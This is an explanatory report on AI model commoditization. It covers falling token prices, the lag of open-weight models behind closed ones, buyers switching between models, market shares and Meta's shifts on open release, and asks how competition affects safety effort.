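# How AI Firms Race When They Expect Models to Become Commodities

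## What does it mean for an AI firm to expect commoditization instead of a decisive prize?

Commoditization is the process by which rival products become so alike that buyers choose among them mainly on price and convenience, as happened with personal computers. Some AI firms expect it to happen to the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and look for profit elsewhere, in computing power, products, distribution or advertising. Other firms act as if someone will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the mental work that people do, and as if the first company to build it will gain a very large and lasting advantage, a decisive prize. A company that believes it is racing for a decisive prize has an obvious reason to cut its safety testing short. It is much harder to say whether a company that expects commoditization has less reason to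 do so, or only a different reason.

### How a model reaches its users

A foundation model ("model" for short) is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that many products can run on it. During training, software processes an enormous body of text, computer code and images on thousands of specialised chips. It adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts well what comes next in a passage. Further training on worked examples and graded answers teaches the model to follow instructions. Training takes weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, costs money for every answer.

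The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. It usually charges per token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Or it can release the model with open weights, as Meta announced in August 2026 that it would do with Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Fortune (2026) explained that this lets anyone download, inspect and modify the model, which people could previously reach only through Meta's own products or API. Any company with suitable chips can then run the model and charge what it likes, and Meta can neither control that price nor recall the copies.

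Most people use a model through a product such as ChatGPT, a search page or a code editor. The product's maker may have trained the model itself, or may pay a frontier lab for it. Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing from very large data centres to both product makers and labs. Three companies may therefore share what a customer pays for an answer, and commoditization of the model would change how they split it.

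### How long does a lead last?

In 2023 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, told investors in a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023). The usual argument is that a good enough model helps its owner build the next one, so a small lead grows. Anthropic still takes this possibility seriously. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company expects it may soon cross its internal threshold for sharply faster AI-driven progress, though it has not found that any current model has crossed it.

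Firms that expect commoditization think that any lead will erode. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this case in *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a model company may suffer a "winner's curse" because it does the hard work of innovation, but a single copy could turn the result into a commodity. He thinks some capable open model will always exist, and that anyone with good data and surrounding software can train it further. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to acquire part of its ability at lower cost.

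The record so far favours Nadella. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. This counts against the 2023 pitch but does not refute it, because the pitch was about the cycles after the 2025 and 2026 models. Nadella also said what would prove him wrong. When Patel asked him to imagine a model that learns on the job in every workplace at once and pools what it learns, Nadella answered that it would be "game set match" if one such model were the most widely used in the world. He doubts that this can happen in every field, country and market segment together. The two camps therefore disagree about whether a lead grows faster than rivals can copy it, and nobody has settled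 that yet.

### Who earns the profit, and what does second place cost?

On the decisive-prize view, the profit goes to whoever owns the best model. Patel pressed Nadella with the argument that once a model can use a computer as well as a human colleague can, the software around it should matter less, and the lab should be able to charge thousands of dollars for the model. Nadella pointed to a setting in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, that automatically picks a model for each task. This is model routing, in which software sends each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for it. He argued that where a router makes the choice, the models are the commodity, and the profit goes to the firm that owns the router, the customer's data or the data centre.

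Nadella's own view of cloud computing weakens his argument. In an earlier *Satya Nadella* interview, in February 2025, Dwarkesh Patel reminded him that people had once dismissed cloud computing as a chip and a box, yet it became very profitable. Nadella replied, "At scale, nothing is commodity," and credited the know-how needed to run data centres in more than 60 regions. A frontier lab could give the same answer about training models. In the November conversation, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, also told Nadella that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen during 2025 from well below 40% to above 60%, even as open models multiplied.

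The two expectations differ most in practice in what they imply for the firm that comes second. Nadella recalled investors telling him, in the early days of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, that Amazon had already won. He did not believe them, because corporate buyers insist on having more than one supplier. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket in 2026, puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at about 28% and Microsoft's at 21%, and Azure's revenue in fiscal year 2025 above $75 billion. Second place in such a market is a very good business. Anthropic set out a different kind of plan in October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before it sells shares to the public. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

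Entering later can even help a firm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a late entrant can use the leader's research for free, knows more about what customers want, and faces less uncertainty about regulation. The paper concludes that if being first brings little advantage, companies are less likely to race to the bottom on safety, because they gain less from speed. Racing here means moving faster than a firm would choose if its rivals were not also moving fast. But the paper adds that AI development may be a perpetual race with no finishing line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. If leading brings at least a moderate advantage, a firm in such a race still has a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between firms are small, as they are under commoditization.

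### Why a firm might want models to be cheap

A firm can try to bring about commoditization rather than wait for it. *Strategy Letter V*, by the software developer Joel Spolsky (2002), gives the classic account of why it would. Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. A company therefore wants the complements of its product to be as cheap as possible. Their price reaches its lowest sustainable level when many sellers offer indistinguishable goods, so Spolsky advised companies to commoditize their complements.

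His best example is MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system for early personal computers. When IBM licensed the system for its PC, Microsoft made sure the licence was not exclusive. Other manufacturers soon cloned the IBM machine with the help of IBM's published documentation, and Microsoft could license the same software to all of them. The manufacturers competed on price, PCs became cheap and nearly identical, and more people bought them. Each one needed an operating system, and Microsoft had fewer rivals than the manufacturers did.

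Suppose, for example, that 1,000 buyers will each pay up to 100 for an AI assistant that consists of a model and a product built around it. If the model costs 60, the product's maker can charge at most 40. If competition pushes the model's price down to 10, the product's maker can charge 90, and buyers still pay 100 for the same assistant. The product's revenue rises from 40,000 to 90,000, while the model's falls from 60,000 to 10,000. The product's maker may earn even more by charging 70, which lowers the total price to 80. If the lower price attracts another 500 buyers, the product's revenue would be 105,000.

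The gain depends on two conditions. First, the product must have something that rivals cannot easily match, or competition will pass the saving on to buyers. Spolsky mocks Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, for helping to turn both software and hardware into commodities, which left it nowhere to earn a margin. Second, making the model cheaper must cost less than it brings in. With the number of buyers fixed at 1,000, the product's maker gains 50,000, so spending 60,000 to train a model and give it away would lose money. The strategy suits very large sellers. It also helps every other company that sells a product built on models, including those that contributed nothing.

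Models are also not yet as easy to swap as hard drives. Spolsky held that a product with any switching cost is not truly a commodity, and Sofi points out that a company that changes models may have to test and rebuild the systems around them.

### Where the main firms stand

What a firm sells suggests what it would like to be cheap. Anthropic earned most of its revenue in 2025 through its API and through other companies that put its models in their products, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology in *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Meta makes its money from advertising, and Fortune (2025) recalls Mark Zuckerberg's claim that giving models away does not hurt Meta's revenue as it would hurt a company that sells access to them. Google has given away browsers and phone software for years, which Gwern's *Laws of Tech* explains as a way to get more people browsing the web, where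 Google can show them advertisements. The evidence for Amazon is thin. An investor newsletter, MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth*, describes the company as sceptical that model developers will dominate the whole industry.

The table's column on what each firm wants to be cheap is inferred from what that firm sells. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

| Firm | Sells mainly | Wants cheap | Position on AGI |
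|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude models | Computing power | Told investors in 2023 that the leaders of 2025–26 would be out of reach |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and access to its models | Computing power | Its stated mission is AGI that benefits all of humanity |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, access to its Gemini models | Whatever brings people to its advertisements and its cloud | Its DeepMind laboratory openly aims at AGI |
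| Meta | Advertising | Models | Zuckerberg wants superintelligence to reach everyone |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, office and coding software | Models | Nadella dismisses self-declared AGI milestones but is building a superintelligence team |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud computing | Models | Doubts that model developers will dominate, on the reading of MBI Deep Dives |

Outsiders have to infer a company's expectations from what its executives say, how it prices and where it spends, and these often conflict. For example, The Decoder quotes Microsoft's Nadella as saying that "the models are getting commoditized" and that OpenAI is really a product company. Yet Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and in June 2026 it unveiled seven models of its own. Nadella's words also serve his business. That same month he urged companies to make sure they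 could swap one model for another, and Sofi observes that this advice, if companies follow it, steers their money towards Azure.

Anthropic sends mixed signals too. It warns of commoditization in its prospectus, writing that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". But companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. Anthropic has also committed $417 billion or more to renting chips and servers, but that spending is consistent with expecting either commoditization or a decisive prize, because the same data centre can train the next model or serve the present one.

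Google and Meta are preparing both for commoditization and for a decisive prize. Google has advertising and a cloud business to fall back on if models become cheap, and it owns shares in Anthropic as well as supplying it. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* notes that Google also earns money by controlling access to its best models. Meta has opened, closed and reopened its models, and it spends heavily to build superintelligence, which Zuckerberg argued should be "broadly distributed" in an August 2026 essay reported by Fortune (2026). Because a rich company can invest for both outcomes, it is more accurate to ask how much weight a firm puts on each expectation than to sort firms into believers and sceptics.

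### What competition can press on

Competition affects safety through safety effort, which is the money, computing power, staff and time a company puts into testing a model and reducing its harms. Those harms vary considerably. Catastrophic risk covers disasters too large for any company to compensate, such as someone building a weapon of mass destruction with a model's help, or a system escaping its operators' control. Everyday harm to users covers bad medical advice, a biased loan decision or an assistant deleting the wrong files. Security means protecting the model and customers' data from thieves and saboteurs, though Askell and colleagues use the word more broadly to include preventing misuse. Anthropic includes all of these among the risks it describes to investors.

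Market pressure to prevent failures differs greatly across these areas. A customer who gets bad answers can leave or sue, so even a firm in a price war has some reason to prevent everyday harm, provided that customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues doubt that they usually can. The pressure is weaker for catastrophic risk, which falls largely on people who never bought the product. On security, theft of the weights would badly hurt a lab that makes its money by selling access to them. A firm that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft, but it still has its users' data to protect.

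A careless company may also harm careful ones. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any firm's frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry.

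## Are AI models becoming interchangeable?

Within eight days in July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot each released a new model priced well below those of the leading labs. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* took the releases as a sign that frontier AI will look more like a commodity than a premium product. If that is right, buyers should switch models for a small saving, and no lab should be able to charge much more than its rivals for long. The market in late 2026 fits this description in some places and not at all in others.

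### How fast are prices falling?

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models reaching a given score on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will last.

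Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes account of how many tokens a model uses, and found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Similarly, the investment research company Morningstar, cited by TechCentral.ie, estimates that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, which is about sevenfold a year.

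Even a monopolist may cut its prices when its costs fall, so falling prices don't prove that models are becoming interchangeable. To try to separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which controlled for the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the rest of the decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. If the algorithms of closed models improved at the same rate, cheaper hardware and competition together account for a further factor of roughly two or three.

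Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training cuts the compute needed for inference about tenfold. Part of the fall in price therefore comes from shifting costs from inference to training, and developers still have to recover those costs.

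Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning at greater length. Buyers who always want the best model therefore pay several times more each year, even though last year's level of ability now costs a fifth to a tenth of what it did.

### Price per token and price per finished task

The cost of a finished task is the price per token times the number of tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per finished task. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that uses only 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $3.33. Neither figure includes the hours that staff spend finding and redoing the failures.

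Token counts can change greatly from one model to the next. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison on university-level maths problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score at its low setting with 5 million. If the price per token had stayed the same, the cost of the test would have fallen by almost 90%. Token counts can also rise, and The Decoder points out that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often generate more text.

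List prices are therefore a poor guide to the final bill. In July 2026 they ranged from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), which argues that an agent's repeated steps and failures affect the bill far more. In Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, an Anthropic spokesman defends the company with the same argument, saying that companies increasingly compare the price of a completed task. But the same article puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at more than 50 times the price per token of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. When both models can finish a task, using fewer tokens will rarely make up a gap that wide, so the more expensive model is better value mainly on tasks where the cheaper one usually fails.

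The average price that customers actually pay is a third measure, and it reflects both price cuts and changes in what customers buy. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks it using its customers' spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports a fall from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune that the decline came partly from labs cutting their prices and partly from customers moving to simpler models. On the developer platform Vercel, the average price fell 13.6% in July entirely because customers switched models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models.

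### How far behind are open models?

Open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score. The gap is 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models have kept pace with the frontier but not caught up. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag on a different index, with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

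The lag is longer in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers can tune a model for well-known public tests, so a company that tries an open model on its own work may find a larger gap than the average.

How much a four-month lag matters depends on the task. Vinay Kuruvila, chief technology officer of the dating app Tinder, thinks today's frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of what Tinder does. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, adds that Tinder's projected AI bill for the year rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July, and that the company has begun sending some users' requests to open models. Once a model does a job well enough, a better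 one adds little, so a rival model released a few months later at a tenth of the price can take the work.

### How easily do buyers switch?

Vercel runs a gateway that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and they can switch models by changing one line of code. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Vercel, DeepSeek's share of use on the platform rose from 1% in April 2026 to 17% in May. Vercel (2026) put DeepSeek at 22.6% of tokens in June, and in July it reached about a quarter. Google's share fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. These figures all come from Vercel, but OpenRouter, which also passes requests to many models, told Hindustan Times that DeepSeek had been the most-used AI company on its service since mid-May.

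Individual customers switch models just as readily. Among the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens through Vercel in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. A quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, which they would have no reason to do if models were true commodities.

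Developers who sign up for a gateway have chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. Other datasets cover different customers. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November at Databricks, whose software large companies use to store and analyse their data. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, reports a lower share in *2026* (2026), its study of business spending. *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Marchandon) relays figures for OpenRouter's own traffic from the consultancy Capgemini. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives Vercel's numbers for September.

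| Source | Whose use | Period in 2026 | Open models' share of use | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Developers on its gateway | July | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, through Banyan Hill | Developers on its gateway | September | 71% | 23% |
| OpenRouter, through Marchandon | Developers and companies on OpenRouter | September | 72% | 27% |
| Databricks, through Blake | Businesses on Databricks | November | 30.9% | – |
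| Menlo Ventures | Businesses | To September | 19% | 4% |

Ramp's data make open models look even rarer. Only 6.4% of its customers that buy AI pay for a routing platform, which Ramp uses as a proxy for using open models. Ramp thinks the true share is lower because these platforms also sell closed models. But its method would miss companies that run open models on their own chips. It also counts companies rather than tokens, so a few very heavy users can dominate token counts but barely affect Ramp's figure. For example, the telecoms group AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. According to 机器之心, AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year.

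Most of the work of switching to a cheaper model is finding out whether it is good enough; changing the line of code is easy. Lindy, a startup that sells an AI executive assistant, built a good deal of internal software to test whether DeepSeek could manage inboxes and calendars as well as Anthropic's Sonnet model. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told Hindustan Times that DeepSeek could, at a tenth of the cost. But Lindy kept a more advanced Anthropic model for its own programming. It is much easier to check whether a model is good enough at sorting emails than at making a large change to a company's code.

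### Why can some labs still charge more?

Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending through Vercel's gateway in July and 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. Vercel values each request at list price, so discounts could make the real premium smaller. But customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so those who pay this much more probably think they get something better.

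Company accounts also suggest that competition is not forcing prices down to cost. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue can also soar in a commodity market if enough new buyers arrive, so costs as a share of revenue are better evidence. Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue to 55% over the same period. Some of that fall comes from spreading the cost of training over many more customers, but it would still be surprising if rivals were forcing the company's prices down to cost. OpenAI publishes less, but *A Change in AI Strategy*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), puts its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, an unaudited figure.

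Business spending on model APIs has also become more concentrated. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Commoditization should instead spread spending across more sellers. Menlo profits if people believe Anthropic is ahead, so its figures aren't enough evidence on their own, but the Vercel data partly support them.

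Some evidence suggests that the premium has a limit. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, TechCentral.ie reports. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that its customers' spending on tokens barely grew in October, rising 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* also found that businesses adopted Fable 5 more slowly than expected. But developers using Vercel's gateway adopted the model quickly, and it accounted for 13.2% of all spending there in July. Ramp's customers are mostly ordinary American businesses, which may explain the difference.

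Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models can hold down prices even where few companies use them, because labs know their customers could leave. If so, labs should cut prices most on the models that have close open substitutes, and the cuts of 2026 broadly fit this prediction. OpenAI cut the price of its cheap Luna model by 80% in July, while Anthropic cut the price of its much more capable Opus by 20% in September.

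### Have closed models become the better bargain?

*Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by Village, a company that sells data and research tools, estimates that open models were the best buy at 41% of budgets in June but only 3% by 31 October. Village estimates each model's capability and cost per task, then finds the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of what a task costs with GPT-5. It attributes the change mainly to two cheap OpenAI releases, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

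Nobody else appears to have published the same calculation, and the headline number is sensitive to its assumptions. When Village widens the budget range to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost, the open share in October rises from 3% to 16%, because tiny open models still lead at the lowest budgets. The method also weights all budgets equally, although real purchases may be concentrated at the low end. It uses the prices of hosted services, which can overstate what an open model costs a company with its own hardware.

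Some independent evidence supports the direction, though not the number. Ramp says that cheap closed models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, rather than open or Chinese ones, drove the growth in volume among its customers. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's September releases cost business customers about 40% to 50% less than the previous versions. But open models' share on Databricks was still rising in November, after both OpenAI releases that Village describes. Customers may take time to react, or they may want something that Village doesn't measure, such as keeping their data on their own machines.

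Village's longer record gives another reason for caution, because open models' share of budgets went from 7% in the middle of 2025 to 52% that September and 26% the following March. One strong, cheap release can capture a wide range of budgets until the next release takes it back. Even if the 3% figure is right, it only counts against the idea that open models will be the cheap ones. It is still consistent with commoditization, because closed labs that repeatedly undercut open rivals are competing on price.

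### Which parts of the market look like a commodity?

AI models already look like commodities for work that is plentiful and easy to check. Google's share of personal-assistant tokens on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half in July, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Models for customer service may also become interchangeable. Customer service made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects such work to suit cheaper and faster models.

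Models for difficult programming and long agent tasks do not yet look like commodities. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money. Marchandon reports that in a Capgemini survey of 500 executives at large companies, nearly six in ten planned to use more open models, but half said they would keep closed ones for tasks complex enough to justify the cost. Ramp found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of its customers' spending in October, slightly more than in September.

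This premium market is lucrative but depends on a small group of customers. Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of them are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Open models are also starting to take work at the lower end of this market. Until June, they had never taken more than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway. Their share doubled in July and reached about 23% by September. The July increase came almost entirely from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which do work that only closed models used to get. Developers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek, even though anyone can download them.

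## Why has Meta given models away, kept them closed and opened them again?

Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3. The American company best known for giving models away is Meta, which released its first Llama model in February 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that Llama gave Meta influence over the AI industry, even as rivals earned more by selling access to theirs. Meta has since closed its best models, started selling access to them, and gone back to releasing some weights.

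### From Llama to Muse

Mark Zuckerberg set out the original reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that giving models away would not hurt Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. He also expected AI to stay so competitive that opening any one model would give away little advantage over the next best, an argument that only works if leads are short. Finally, he wrote that Apple's limits on phone apps had held Meta back for years, and he did not want a rival to be able to do the same with AI.

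Llama 4 got a lukewarm reception in April 2025. In the interview *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth said that the company had put all its ideas for future models into Llama 3 and left nothing in development for the next one. Other labs had kept exploring, and Llama 4 came out behind them on reasoning and several other techniques. Bosworth said the disappointment led Zuckerberg to see AI as the foundation of the whole company rather than one bet among many.

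Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that two days after their first call, Wang sent him a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional people and a willingness to start from scratch. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had mainly wanted to make sure that nobody could shut Meta out, but in the June 2025 memo announcing the division, which Fortune (2025) obtained, he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way".

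His view of open release changed as well. That summer he published a policy paper on superintelligence which, as The Decoder read it, was more cautious about open source and suggested that Meta would keep its most advanced AI to itself. The new division's first model, released in April 2026, was closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described it as the start of a "ground-up overhaul". Just before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* had reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models later, after holding back some parts and checking for new safety risks, but would keep some of the largest proprietary. In July, Meta launched a paid API alongside *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and so began selling access to its models, which the 2024 letter had said was not its business.

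In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. The same day, Zuckerberg promised more open releases in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "in coming weeks".

Meta released the weights just over nine weeks after promising them. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced them on 15 October, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported the release the same day. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the model derives from Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Meta made the promise, but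 three days before the weights appeared, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First Llama | Open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with paid access through Meta's API |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
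| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open |

### What does an advertising company gain from open weights?

Advertising has to cover the cost of every answer that Meta's free assistant gives. Meta (2026) reported that 3.64 billion people used its apps on an average day in September. If half of them asked ten questions a day and each answer took 1,000 tokens, the assistant would use about 18 trillion tokens a day. That would cost Meta $6.6 billion a year at $1 per million tokens, or $660 million at 10 cents. Outside engineers, whom Meta does not pay, can therefore save it a lot of money by finding cheaper ways to run an open model. Muse Spark Open already works with vLLM, llama.cpp and other widely used programs for running models. The saving shrinks if Meta's own apps run on a closed model of a different design, because the improvements may not carry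 over.

Independence from rivals also matters to Meta. Bosworth told Kantrowitz in July 2026 that Meta was renting models from some of its competitors. Training its own model would free Meta from them whether or not it published the weights. Open release adds some insurance. If many companies build on open models and keep improving them, Meta will have decent models to use the next time its own researchers produce a disappointing one.

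Open release also lowers the prices rivals can charge, which fits Spolsky's advice to make a product's complements cheaper. Labs that depend on API revenue have to compete with Together AI, Fireworks and several other hosting companies that offer Muse Spark Open. Those labs then have less money to spend on winning the consumers whose attention Meta sells to advertisers. Meta gives up some API revenue of its own, but that is probably small compared with its total revenue of $64.6 billion in a single quarter.

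This motive explains Meta's open releases in the Llama years better than its return to open weights in 2026, because Chinese companies now supply cheap open models and Meta could let them bear the cost. In Meta's own table of test results, reported by Arab48, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, though Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Nolan suggests that Meta may want to regain momentum after several models fell short, and that open weights give it a political argument for government support. According to Axios, Wang also wants developers to have an American open model.

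Zuckerberg's position on distillation suits a company that is behind. His essay defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and says the United States cannot lead in open source if it restricts its own labs from distilling other models. Meta used distillation to make Muse Glimmer, though it trained that model on the outputs of its own Muse Spark. If labs may freely learn from one another's models, leads get shorter and models become commodities faster. This does the most harm to labs that depend on selling access to their models and the least to a follower with an advertising business. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing so. Zuckerberg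 would rather loosen the rules for American labs, and he opposes restricting access to foreign open models.

### Does Meta really expect models to become commodities?

The complement strategy alone cannot explain how much Meta is spending. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. In the third quarter it invested more cash than its operations brought in, so its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that AI spending and legal settlements together squeezed Meta's profits.

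Zuckerberg recalled discussing in late 2025 whether to spend "$100 billion or $200 billion", a figure that Witman treats as off the cuff, and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times to tell him that the model had to be good, because failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta would have had less reason to worry about its model's quality if it had been certain that all models would soon be interchangeable, though Li would also have had reason to worry if she simply thought the company was about to waste a great deal of money.

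The size of the spending doesn't prove that Meta is chasing a decisive prize either, because a company that plans to serve agents to billions of people needs enormous data centres even if every model is a commodity. The essay promises everyone a personal agent that works around the clock. If such an agent used fifty times as many tokens as the chatbot in the example above, serving half of Meta's daily users would cost about $330 billion a year at $1 per million tokens and $33 billion at 10 cents.

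Meta's executives have also disagreed about whether the value lies in models or products. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* cites a New York Times report that Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Bosworth and another long-serving executive, Chris Cox, wanted to build products people would use, drawing on Facebook and Instagram data. Bosworth's comments to Kantrowitz fit that account. He said that having a state-of-the-art model is very important but "doesn't mean you win", and that it has to come with product, distribution and the consumer experience.

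In his essay, Zuckerberg calls AI "likely the most competitive industry in history" and says others copy an innovation within months, which sounds like commoditization. But he also concludes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost. He thinks short leads make speed more important. For the same reason, he opposes policies that would delay American releases by even a month, although he allows that more time to reduce new risks may be worthwhile when American labs are further ahead.

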